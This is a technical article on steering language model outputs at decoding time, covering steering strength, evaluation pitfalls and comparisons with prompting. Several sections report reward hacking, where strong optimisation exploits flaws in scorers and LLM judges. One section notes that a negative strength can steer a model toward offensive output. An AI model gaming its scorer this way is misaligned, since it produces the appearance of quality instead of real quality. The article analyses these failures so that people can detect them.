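4. Wherever the two prompts lead to very different probabilities, the program lowers the temperature, which makes the favoured tokens more likely still.

Xia and Deng tried this on eight open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and GPT-4.1 compared the results with the same models' answers without steering. The reported net win rate, which is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, averaged 64.4% for helpfulness, 30% for honesty and 11.5% for harmlessness. A method that won 80% of comparisons and lost 16% would score 64%, even if its winning answers were only slightly better.

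GPT-4.1 both set the strength and judged the result. A more serious gap in the comparison is that the plain models received no instruction to be helpful, harmless or honest, and the paper doesn't test that instruction at λ = 0. Some of the gain must come from the instruction, and we can't tell from the figures how much the exaggeration added. Pei and colleagues' film reviews are better evidence on that point, though they come from a much weaker model. Xia and Deng tested the temperature step separately on Llama 2 7B Chat. It raised net wins by 17.9 points on helpfulness and lowered them by 2.1 on harmlessness.

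### Extra passes and borrowed judgement

Every contrast needs at least two passes through the main model for each token, and He and colleagues measured about twice the computing time of ordinary prompting. SDA also has to write a first answer and have it judged. Dekoninck and colleagues recovered much of the time by having the model draft several tokens from one prompt, then check them all in a single pass with the other. With one extra prompt at a weight of 0.5, time per token fell from about 49 milliseconds to between 30 and 33, compared with 25 for the plain model. The saving shrinks as the strength rises, because the check rejects more of the draft.

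High settings can also break the text. Pei and colleagues got nonsense when the multiplier on the difference went above about 2.5 (λ = 1.5), and He and colleagues ran into numerical problems at around λ = 4. The ratio between two tiny probabilities can be enormous, so a token that makes no sense under either prompt may get the highest score. Limiting the choice to tokens that are already fairly likely reduces the problem.

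The harder problem is that the score depends entirely on how the model interprets the prompt. In a direct test of that interpretation, He and colleagues used the contrast to classify hateful tweets. They gave the model two or three statements that a tweet might imply, such as "immigrants are taking over", and picked the one that made the tweet most likely. For tweets about Black people, the chosen statement was correct 82% of the time, compared with 88% for human labellers. For tweets about Muslims, it was correct 60.5% of the time, compared with 63% for humans and 50% for guessing between the two options.

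A contrasting prompt can have an unintended effect that is hard to notice in an average. Pei and colleagues had OPT predict the pronoun in sentences about 40 occupations, and steered it away from a description of the text as showing gender stereotypes. They measured bias as the distance from an even split between male and female pronouns, and the average fell from 0.201 to 0.157. But their full results show that female pronouns became more likely for 33 of the 40 occupations, including some where they were already the more likely choice. Mechanics went from 28% female to 51%, and hairdressers from 70% to 75%. The phrase "gender stereotypes" had apparently worked much like "male pronouns", so steering away from it made female pronouns more likely.

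## Setting the strength and checking the result

No single steering strength γ suits every model, scorer and task. The practical way to choose one is a sweep, which means generating text at a range of strengths and measuring what changes.

### Running a sweep

1. Collect prompts from the model's normal work, plus some that tend to provoke the unwanted attribute. Keep a share of them back for the last step.
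2. Generate several answers to each of the other prompts at γ = 0 and at rising strengths, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8.
3. Score the answers for the attribute, fluency, variety and success at the task, using a scorer that took no part in the steering.
4. Plot the attribute against the other measures and look for the point where a little more of the attribute starts to cost a lot.
5. Test that setting on the prompts kept back, and on inputs unlike the scorer's training data, such as other subjects, other dialects and longer conversations.

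These invented results are for a customer service bot that an operator wants to make more polite:

| γ | Politeness, steering scorer | Politeness, separate scorer | Share of distinct words | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 78% |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 51% |

Raising the strength from 2 to 4 improves the separate scorer's result by 0.01 but lowers the rate of resolved requests by 12 points, so 2 is the sensible choice. An operator who looked only at the steering scorer would choose a strength of 8.

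The best setting can change with the input. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) steers models that repeatedly revise a whole text instead of writing from left to right. More rounds of steering raised the score, but beyond a certain point the model began producing text that exploited flaws in the scorer. The best number of rounds differed between datasets.

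### Signs that the strength is too high

Repetition is the easiest sign of excessive steering to spot. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tried to make small models write about a given concept, mostly by editing their internal state. The edits that worked often pushed the concept too far. One model, steered towards carrots, repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Strongly steered models also failed to follow instructions and gave more similar answers to different prompts.

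Rising perplexity is the usual warning sign, but perplexity can be a poor guide to fluency. The steered reviews from the Conditional Attribute Transformer had more than twice the perplexity of Director's. However, repetition can lower perplexity, and good writing can raise it, such as one model's description of a sound as "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0 between perplexity and fluency as rated by a language model. Those ratings agreed fairly well with human ones (κ = 0.62).

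A much simpler measure, the number of distinct words divided by the total, had a 0.81 correlation with fluency. The carrot sentence has six distinct words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6, and writing it twice halves the ratio. Longer texts naturally repeat more words, so the operator should compare texts of equal length. The measure may also miss damage subtler than repetition.

Evasive answers are harder to detect. An apology like the one Director gave in reply to abuse is fluent, varied and inoffensive, and a bot that gave it to everyone would score very well on toxicity tests. Only a measure of whether the answer served its purpose will reveal the evasion, so the sweep needs one.

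### Why γ is not a percentage

Setting γ to 2 does not produce twice as much of an attribute as setting it to 1, partly because γ's effect depends on how confident the scorer is. If a scorer gives two words 0.9 and 0.1, γ = 2 multiplies the odds between them by 81. If a less confident scorer gives the same words 0.6 and 0.4, γ = 2 multiplies the odds by only 2.25, and the operator would need a γ of about 11 to reach 81.

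Other methods have the same problem. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) changes the tense of a model's output by adding a direction to its internal state. For one task, the strengths tested ranged from 5 to 40 in Llama 3 8B and from 200 to 800 in Qwen 2 7B.

A second reason is that steering one token at a time differs from weighting whole texts. Suppose the next token is either A or B, and the model gives them equal probability. Token A always leads to a text that scores 0.5. Token B leads to a text that scores either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Both tokens therefore have an expected score of 0.5. Weng and colleagues call this expected score the expected attribute probability.

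| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score (γ = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Token by token, γ = 2: square the expected score | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Whole texts, γ = 2: square each text's score, then average | 0.5² = 0.25 | (1² + 0²) / 2 = 0.5 |

The two calculations agree at γ = 1. At γ = 2, token-by-token steering still makes A and B equally likely, while weighting whole texts makes B twice as likely as A.

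After B, steering with a perfect scorer always avoids the continuation that scores 0, so every B text scores 1. With token-by-token steering, half the texts start with A and half with B, and the average score is 0.75. Raising γ from 1 to 2, or to 100, does not change that average. With whole-text weighting, the average rises from 0.75 at γ = 1 to 0.83 at γ = 2 and approaches 1 as γ grows.

People who ask for more of an attribute usually have whole-text weighting in mind. This is as infeasible as computing an exact score, so token-by-token steering is the practical substitute. A sweep is needed to show what each steering setting does, and a slider for users should be labeled with those measured results rather than values of γ.

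### Varying the strength from word to word

A fixed γ pushes equally hard on every word, including words that grammar has almost settled. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, adjust the strength at each token using entropy, which is low when one candidate dominates and high when many are about equally likely. The program measures the entropy of the model's probabilities over a shortlist of candidates, does the same for their attribute scores, and gives each of the two lists an exponent:

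α = 1 + 1 / (1 + entropy)

new probability ∝ P(token | text so far)^α(model) × P(attribute | text so far, token)^(λ × α(score))

The operator sets λ, which has the same role as γ. The list with lower entropy gets more weight. A list with one dominant candidate has an entropy near 0 and an exponent near 2, while a list of 20 equally likely candidates has an entropy of 3.0 and an exponent of 1.25.

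Shin and colleagues always pick the top-ranked token, so only the ratio of the two exponents matters. With a shortlist of 20, the effective strength ranges from about 0.6λ, when the model's probabilities are concentrated and the scorer's are spread out, to 1.6λ in the opposite case. In their chatbot, entropy was lowest for prepositions and much higher for nouns and adjectives, so the method tends to leave grammar unchanged and steer where several words could fit.

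They tested it on chatbots that had to reply with a given emotion, such as happiness or anger. They tuned λ for each method until the replies were as grammatical as the unsteered chatbot's before comparing accuracy, which is fairer than comparing methods at arbitrary strengths. Varying the strength raised accuracy from 77.0% to 81.0% for FUDGE and from 79.9% to 82.8% for Director. Three human experts also rated Director's replies higher, at 3.19 out of 5 for showing the right emotion, up from 2.82, and 3.15 for making sense, up from 2.75.

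These gains came from a chatbot with 176 million weights. With Llama 2 7B, the gain on the same conversations was only 0.2 percentage points. The gain was 2.7 points on a second dataset, but that dataset had no emotion labels, so the researchers labeled it with the same classifier they used for evaluation.

To control several attributes, the method multiplies their scores together, giving each its own exponent. If two attributes favour different words, the more decisive scorer has more influence on that word. The method does not check whether the attributes are compatible, and combining them still reduces accuracy. On the second dataset, Llama 2 made the right kind of conversational move (such as a question or a promise) 42.5% of the time when that was the only target, but 28.9% when it also had to show an emotion. With a fixed strength, the figure was lower, at 23.9%.

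### Attributes that pull against each other

*C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with conflict more directly, by rewriting the model's draft. It covers 17 attributes of emotion, style, tone and topic, as well as toxicity, and the user sets a level from 0 to 1 for each wanted attribute.

For the draft, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 on each attribute and combined the copies' next-token probabilities Q:

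new probability ∝ Q₁^(*w*₁/*W*) × Q₂^(*w*₂/*W*) × …

Here *w* is the requested level and *W* is the sum of all the levels. A request for joy 1.0 and fear 0.7 gives exponents of 0.59 and 0.41. The exponents always add up to 1, so this stage sets the mixture of attributes but not their overall strength. For example, a request for joy alone has the same effect at 0.1 as at 0.9.

The rewriting stage is meant to get the levels right. Small classifiers score the draft for every attribute, and the program calculates an "energy", where lower is better:

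energy = Σ *a* × |score − requested level| + Σ *b* × |score − score before the rewrite|

The first sum measures how far the text is from the request. The second penalises changes to attributes that the current rewrite should leave alone, and the weight *b* is larger for attributes that usually change along with the one being adjusted. The next steps combine prompting with filtering. Another copy of Llama 2 turns the biggest errors into written instructions, such as to raise the humour slightly, and the program keeps a rewrite only if it lowers the energy. Finding such a rewrite takes about four attempts per round.

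Li and colleagues tested the method on short stories with one pair of attributes that conflict (fear 0.7 and joy 1.0) and one pair that overlap (romance 0.7 and love 0.7). They compared it with a single prompt requesting the same levels and with Dekoninck and colleagues' method of adding and subtracting models.

| Method | Average error, conflict | Average error, overlap | Change in other attributes, conflict | Change in other attributes, overlap |
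|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting models | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| One written request | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| C3TG | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

C3TG made many attempts at each story and kept only rewrites that its classifiers scored as improvements. The paper doesn't say whether different classifiers measured the final errors. In a broader test on the same collection of stories, human experts rated how well the results matched the requested attributes, giving C3TG 4.74 out of 5 and ordinary prompting 4.73. But they rated C3TG's stories as more fluent, at 4.53 against 3.97.

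### When a higher score means worse text

Strong steering produces the texts that a scorer rates most highly, including some that it overrates. *TESS 2* (2025) gives an extreme example from another model that revises whole texts. A steering weight of 0.25 improved the model's results on a standard test of answer quality by three points. At much higher weights, the output was mostly dashes, but the scorer still rated it highly.

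Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied this with filtering, where the program picks the highest-scoring of *n* finished answers and a larger *n* means stronger optimisation. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They treated one reward model's scores as the true quality and trained much smaller models to imitate its preferences, sometimes with errors in a quarter of the labels. As *n* grew, the small model's score for the chosen answer kept rising. In many runs the true quality rose at first and then fell. In others it fell from the start, so the best result came from not filtering at all.

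Picking the highest-scoring answer can give poor results even when the scorer is mostly accurate. In a controlled experiment, the scorer was exactly right except on its top-rated 5% of answers, which it ranked in the wrong order. With 50 answers to choose from, the highest-scoring one comes from that 5% about 92% of the time. With 50 or more answers, drawing one at random with the odds tilted towards high scores gave results about 10% better than always picking the top score.

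Some scoring errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that overrates every text by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so stronger selection can't make the results worse. The dangerous errors are concentrated in the texts that steering favours.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as the strength rises. It may only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They also showed how to find the peak when a program weights whole answers by their scores. At the best strength, the score and the true quality are uncorrelated among the answers the program produces. If higher-scoring answers are still better by an independent measure, steering harder should improve quality. The proof doesn't cover token-by-token steering, but the same check is probably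 a useful guide there too. It takes little work, since it needs independent ratings for only one sample of answers at each strength.

### Judging success with the scorer that did the steering

The most common mistake in testing attribute control is to measure the result with the same classifier that steered the text. Suppose a model writes 100 texts, half of them polite, and the classifier passes 40 of the polite ones and 5 of the rude ones. If the program keeps only the texts that pass, the classifier will classify all 45 as polite, although only 40 of them, or 89%, are. Stronger steering can widen this gap while the measured figure stays high.

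A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes, so it should have a different design and be trained on different labels. Otherwise both may share a bias, such as the one against African American English. *ECO Decoding* used separate classifiers for steering and evaluation but trained both on the same set of conversations, so its human ratings are better evidence.

A language model judge doesn't remove the problem if the system can optimise against the judge. *Optimizing the Score* cites a case in which an automatic search for better prompts raised a score for the quality of a model's reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the model copy the expected wording but didn't make it more precise at finding defects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how such a search exploited the judge's sensitivity to keywords, because imitating keywords was easier than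 doing the task well. Over six rounds, the researchers tried to bring a judge of code quality closer to expert ratings of 54 collections of code. Four rounds of rewording its instructions achieved nothing, and the only improvement came from forcing the judge to write its reasons before its score.

Any automatic judge needs to be checked against human ratings. Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. Their automatic judge agreed well with their ratings when recognising the concept (κ = 0.78), but much less when assessing whether a text followed its instructions (κ = 0.46).

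### *The Illusion of Control*

A system can score perfectly on its own classifiers while writing nonsense. Bing and Shao (2026) demonstrated this in *The Illusion of Control* with a model that writes restaurant reviews. Its encoder compresses a review into a code of 128 numbers, 32 for each of four attributes: sentiment, cuisine, tense and the writer's gender as labelled in the dataset. A classifier head predicts each attribute from its 32 numbers. Another part feeds the code into the layers of a language model, which learns to reproduce the review.

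When someone asks for a new review, there is no text to encode, so the program has to find a code for the requested attributes. The obvious method is to start with a rough code and adjust it in 50 small steps until the classifiers assign it the requested labels. Bing and Shao call this classifier inversion.

It failed on all four language models tested, which had between 124 million and 1.5 billion weights. On average, the reviews had 41% to 47% of the requested attributes, compared with 42.5% from guessing. A request for a negative review of a bar produced a string of words like "class", "kids" and "special". Other outputs were grammatical but read like city news or notes on a television show. A language model used as a judge classified none of the 20 texts it was given as a fluent review.

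This problem did not appear until the writing stage. The training measurements looked good to the end, and the classifier heads gave the invented codes the right labels. But the heads had learned only from codes of real reviews, and nothing in the search kept the invented codes similar to those. Bing and Shao measured distance from the centre of the real codes, on a scale where a typical real code is at 1.0, and found the invented ones at 3.3 to 3.7. Such a code disturbed the internal state of Llama 3.2 1B about 40 times as much as a real one.

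Adding a penalty for straying from the real codes repaired part of the damage. A better repair was to stop inverting the classifiers and train a small network to predict the average code of real reviews with the requested labels. These are the shares of attributes that came out right, for combinations that were in the training data:

| Source of the code | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier inversion | 43.0% | 41.5% |
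| Inversion with a penalty for distance | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Predicted average code | 67.7% | 81.7% |

The average works well because it drops the quirks of individual reviews. Averaging the codes of 256 real reviews did about as well as the trained network. With GPT-2 Medium and a combination of attributes new to the model, however, the predicted code still scored lower than CTRL-style control codes, at 61.5% compared with 68.3%.

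Bing and Shao limit their claim to systems of this kind, but the cause is relevant to any use of γ. Their search maximised only the classifiers' scores. In the steering formula, the language model's own probability keeps the text close to ordinary writing, but it has less weight as γ rises.

Even separate evaluation classifiers sometimes scored the broken text highly. In one test, inversion scored 64% with Llama 3.2 1B on a single new combination of attributes (a negative, present-tense review by a man of an American restaurant), because the evaluator tended to label gibberish as negative, male and present tense. In a test of sentiment alone, with Llama 3 8B, one evaluator scored the inverted codes at 50%, no better than chance, and another at 92%. Bing and Shao say that the second evaluator labels broken text as positive by default. That can't be the whole explanation, because it also labelled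 83% of the texts that were supposed to be negative as negative. Perhaps the broken text still contained a few words with the right tone. The perplexity of 432, compared with 17 for codes from real reviews, was a clearer sign that the text was broken.

An operator can guard against this by giving the evaluator scrambled text to see which labels it prefers, and by working out what guessing would score. Guessing scores 42.5% on the same benchmark of restaurant reviews, so the published results for FUDGE (41.7%) and PPLM (42.5%) are not evidence of even partial control.

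### Turning the dial the other way

A scorer that recognises offensive text can also help a model produce it. With a negative γ, the steering formula divides by the score instead of multiplying by it. In the message about Sam from accounts, γ = −1 raises the probability of "idiot" from 0.50 to 0.90. Replacing each score with one minus the score, or swapping the expert and anti-expert in DExperts, has much the same effect.

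This has legitimate uses, such as writing a villain's dialogue or producing abusive messages to test a moderation filter. But Shin and colleagues warn that someone could also steer a chatbot towards bias, and they want such uses restricted. Whoever sets γ decides how the model responds to all its users, who may have no way to tell that it has changed.

A company that hosts a model can keep the setting on its own servers and let customers change it only above a fixed minimum. A teacher could then make a tutoring bot more polite than usual but not rude. The program should also limit which attributes customers can choose and reject any scorer they supply, since a new scorer for rudeness with a positive γ would bypass the minimum. A record of changes would help the company trace a sudden shift in tone.

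Anyone who has the model's weights can remove all of these limits, because they run the program that applies them. Withholding the scorer wouldn't help much, since a pair of contrasting prompts can replace it. A developer who releases weights should therefore assume that some users will set γ as far as possible in the wrong direction, and should also test negative values before release.

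## How attribute control compares with prompting

An operator who wants a politer chatbot can write "be polite" at the top of the conversation, without labeling data or training a model. Prompting also becomes more effective as models get better at following instructions. In most direct comparisons, it has matched or beaten methods with an adjustable strength, but those tests mostly used small or old models and measured answers to single requests. Attribute scores may be more useful when the operator needs a particular degree of an attribute, or when users try to persuade the model to ignore its instructions.

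### What each method can ask for

An instruction can contain conditions and exceptions. "Be polite, but never apologise for a delay that the customer caused" takes a few seconds to write. A scorer could learn that rule only from labelled examples, and the raters would need to see the whole conversation to know who caused the delay.

*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) made scorers easier to build. The developer gives the model the kind of prompts it will face in use and collects its answers. A capable language model then labels each answer according to a written description of the attribute, and the scorer learns from those labels. A developer can therefore build a scorer for "understandable by a 5-year-old" without a data collection project. The method also avoids the common mismatch of training a sentiment scorer on film reviews and then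 using it to steer chat or news. But the scorer learns the labelling model's interpretation of the description, so it can repeat the same misreading that would have made a prompt fail.

Prompts did badly at exact counting. When Ashok and Póczos prompted Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model from 2023, for exactly five words, it complied 12% of the time. Prompting never produced exactly two verbs, and neither did the other methods they tried. One of those, NeuroLogic, lets the model finish the text after each candidate word and scores the result. It produced exactly two sentences every time, compared with 92% for prompting, but did worse than prompting at producing exactly one sentence.

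### Two comparisons with opposite results

Ashok and Póczos also compared prompts directly with scores applied during decoding. For most style tasks they took 50 openings, had each method write one continuation, and paid three crowd workers to rate each text from 1 to 10. The prompts were as plain as "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment", and nobody tuned them. One of the researchers wrote continuations too, as a human baseline. These are the ratings for how well the texts showed the requested attribute, with Mistral 7B Instruct as the model:

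| Requested attribute | FUDGE | Instruction | Human writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 7.35 | 7.86 | 7.92 |
| Positive | 7.49 | 8.11 | 8.04 |
| About world news | 7.14 | 7.89 | 7.84 |
| Sensationalist | 7.18 | 7.20 | 7.24 |
| Exciting | 6.97 | 7.53 | 7.44 |

FUDGE raised the non-toxicity rating from 6.48 to 7.38 on the version of Mistral without instruction training. The instruction helped more, and it produced texts that were at least as fluent. Most of the gaps between the two methods are only about half a point, on samples of 50 texts or fewer, but they all favor the instruction.

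Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, came to the opposite conclusion. Earlier papers had each used their own prompts and their own classifier, so Lorandi and Belz ran 12 systems on the same four sets of openings and averaged the results of three classifiers. Only two of the systems were prompted models, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat, both from 2023. The other ten were specialised systems, mostly built on versions of GPT-2. The table gives the share of texts with the requested attribute for some of the systems. Prior CTG, which scored highest, fine-tunes a small set of learned numbers that go in front of the text.

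| System | Sentiment | Topic | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% | 53.9% |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | not tested |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2, instruction only | 90.7% | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| Falcon, instruction only | 79.8% | 45.9% | 29.3% |

Llama 2 nearly matched the best systems on sentiment but fell far behind on topic. All three topic classifiers had learned their categories from AG News, a collection of news stories also used to develop GeDi. An instruction to write about "business" doesn't specify how AG News separates business from world news, so part of the gap may reflect familiarity with the labels. Adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered Llama 2's sentiment score from 90.7% to 82.1%.

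DExperts' score of 50.4% on sentiment looks wrong. A system would get that score by ignoring the request, and the original DExperts paper reported 95.4% on one of the same sets of openings. An error in passing the request to the system seems more likely than the method having no effect. Of the eight results that Lorandi and Belz could compare with the original papers, five were lower in the new test and three were higher.

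The human ratings in the 2024 study deserve more weight than these classifier scores, because a classifier can give text a high score for resembling the classifier's training data. Neither study provides much evidence about current models.

### AxBench and the tests that followed

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test of prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering. Activation steering changes the model's internal state while it writes, usually by adding a direction associated with a concept. The operator can adjust the strength of this change, as with an attribute score. But attribute scores don't change the internal state, so the results apply to them only indirectly.

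The test covered 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2, an open Google model. For each concept, Gemma had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. In the prompting condition, another language model wrote the prompt. A judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

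| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (best activation steering) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means (activation steering) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder (activation steering) | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting was the only method that improved much with the larger model. It performed best even though Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths of activation steering for every concept and kept the best, while making only one attempt with the prompt. Increasing the strength made answers less relevant with every steering method, much as a high γ does.

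Later work has narrowed the gap. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, an objective for training a steering direction on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. RePS outperformed earlier objectives on four sizes of Gemma. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparse autoencoders can come close to LoRA if labelled data guides the choice of features. That is a large improvement, but LoRA itself was well behind prompting.

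*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) presents a steering method that imitates prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte ran a model with and without an instruction and subtracted one internal state from the other at every token. The instruction strongly affected some tokens and barely affected others, whereas most activation steering applies the same strength everywhere. So they trained a small add-on that reads the internal state and sets the steering strength at each token. On AxBench, their best version scored 1.12 with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.075 for prompting, and 0.87 with Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.73, though the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant. The results on formatting rules were mixed. Prompting did better on Gemma 2 9B, which followed 85.7% of written instructions and at most 71.9% of steered ones, and on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Steering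 did better on Gemma 2 2B (68.7% against 66.8%) and on Mistral 7B (69.2% against 61.8%).

The comparison also depends on how specific the request is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested requests at three levels of specificity. The broadest might be to sound enthusiastic, the next to use celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest to include the word "hooray". They scored answers from 0 to 4, much as AxBench does. With Gemma 2 9B, RePS averaged 3.02 on the broadest requests and prompting averaged 2.96. On the narrowest requests, RePS fell to 1.92 and the difference-in-means method to 0.09, while prompting rose to 3.12. Results for a Qwen and a Llama model followed a similar pattern.

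Attribute scores probably don't have this weakness, because a program that adjusts next-token probabilities can raise the probability of "hooray" directly. In Lorandi and Belz's study, a specialised system that inserts and replaces words included all four requested keywords every time, while Llama 2 did so 28% of the time when prompted.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested models with at most about 9 billion weights, as did Xu and colleagues. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* also covered larger Gemma 3 models, and RePS narrowed prompting's lead without removing it. In AxBench, prompting did better on the larger of the two model sizes, which suggests that it would do better still on a stronger model, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

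### Asking for a little more

A prompt can ask for a degree only in words such as "slightly" or "much". Chang and colleagues tested how well models follow such words with 2,048 rewriting requests (64 texts with 32 goals each). The goals covered reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, all of which a program can measure on a scale from 0 to 1. "Slightly" meant a change of less than 0.2 and "much" a change of more than 0.5, and the scoring used the same bands, so models didn't lose marks because the words were vague.

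The median distance between the text requested and the text produced was 0.77 for random results, 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.43 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with a median miscalibration of 0.46 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 for the 8B version, but they were barely better at leaving other qualities unchanged. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal as well.

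With more specific instructions and without the line telling it to change nothing else, the 8B model's miscalibration fell to 0.44, but its side effects stayed high. Having the program measure four versions from the 8B model and keep the closest worked better than rewording the prompt. This reduced the median distance to 0.40, slightly better than a single attempt by GPT-4.1.

Chang and colleagues didn't test attribute scores on these requests. An operator can set γ to 1.3 or 1.4, a finer adjustment than any adverb in a prompt allows, but has to test a range of values to find out what each one does. Scores can have the same side effects as prompts. For example, a scorer for reading difficulty trained on academic papers would also favour formal words.

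Steering can also disturb text that needs no correction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that pushes Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty whenever the model's internal state falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Many neutral tokens fell on that side, so the method kept intervening in harmless answers, and the model lost 16 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Another method in the same tests stayed within about 3 points of the original model. A scorer that often flags harmless text could cause similar damage at a high γ.

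### What "enthusiastic" does to an article

The words in a prompt may not mean the same thing to the model as to the person who wrote them. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, built a kind of thesaurus to find such differences:

1. The model writes texts with a word such as "enthusiastic" in the prompt.
2. The program calculates how the numbers representing a plain prompt would have to change to make those texts more likely. Averaged over 100 prompts, this gives one direction for each word.
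3. Two words count as similar for the model if their directions are nearly parallel.
4. Three people say whether they would expect a text written to fit one word to fit the other as well.
5. If the model's answer and the people's unanimous answer conflict, the program generates new texts with and without the word, and GPT-4 compares them.

Asking Llama 3 8B for an "enthusiastic" text made the text more dishonest 97% of the time, and asking for a "humorous" one made it more inaccurate every time. Asking Mistral 7B to be "witty" made its output more disrespectful in 98% of cases. One enthusiastic article announced, as a mind-boggling new finding, that the James Webb Space Telescope had detected water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars.

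These figures come from pairs of words that the method picked out as likely faults, and "more dishonest" means only more dishonest than the plain version. Some of the faults are mild. For example, GPT-4 judged a playful article on wildlife photography that told photographers not to sneak up on animals like a ninja "more unpleasant". But side effects were also common among pairs that people found unexpected and that the researchers chose without the model's thesaurus. For Llama 3, they appeared in 48% of cases on average, compared with 80% for the pairs the full method found. GPT-4's verdicts seem fairly reliable, since it agreed with the three human raters 97% of the time when they were unanimous.

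An operator who knows that a word has a side effect can try another. Jones and colleagues suggest "energetic" instead of "enthusiastic". An enthusiasm scorer trained on examples from advertising could have the same fault, though the developer could check the labelled texts for exaggeration. This check would be harder if the scorer learned from a language model's labels, because the model might label an exaggerated text as a good example of enthusiasm.

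### Long conversations and hostile users

An instruction at the start of a conversation becomes a smaller part of the input as the conversation grows. The steering formula applies the same γ to every token, so an attribute score should keep its effect better than an instruction does. This is inferred from how the methods work. The comparisons above didn't test it, because Chang and colleagues used single requests and AxBench cut answers off at 128 tokens. The scorer also has to process the growing conversation, and a scorer trained on short comments may become less accurate after forty messages.

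There is slightly more evidence on users who argue with the instructions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reports that, when the aim was to keep a concept out of the text, trained steering withstood prompts that defeated a written prohibition. Castillo and colleagues' separate label input was also harder to override than a list of features in the prompt. Both methods work inside the model, but users can't override an attribute score or Dearnaley's ban on tags either. The only way around the score is to use insults that the scorer doesn't recognise, such as new slang or odd spellings.

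### Checking what the control is doing

Anyone can read a prompt, so a manager or regulator can see what the operator asked for. They can't tell from the prompt what the model will do, as the word "enthusiastic" shows, and Demski made a similar complaint about prompts. They can tell even less from a value of γ, because they would also need to know how the scorer learned the attribute. But the program can record the score of every word and show where the text began to go wrong.

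Reading a concept from the model's internal state is easier than steering with it. Wu and colleagues tested how often each method rated a text with the concept above one without it. The difference-in-means method, one of the weaker ones at steering, did so 94.2% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a language model prompted to do the rating. An operator could therefore control the model with a prompt and use an internal score, which takes little compute, to flag problems.

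### A rude customer and a complaint record

Suppose a customer writes to a delivery company's assistant, "Your driver is a lazy idiot. Put that on record." The assistant has to answer politely and then write a complaint record that quotes the customer exactly.

An offensiveness score suits the reply. If the model is tempted to answer in kind, the score lowers the probability of insults, however rude the customer gets. In the record, the same score does harm. After "Customer said: 'Your driver is a lazy", the model is almost certain that the next word is "idiot", because it is copying. With invented probabilities and the usual scores for being inoffensive, steering has this effect:

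| Next word | Model's probability | Score | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.29 | under 0.001 |
| person | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| worker | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

At a control strength of γ = 2, the record misquotes the customer about 71% of the time. At γ = 5, which worked best for Director's safety test, it almost always does. A test of tone would miss these errors because the false records are fluent and polite.

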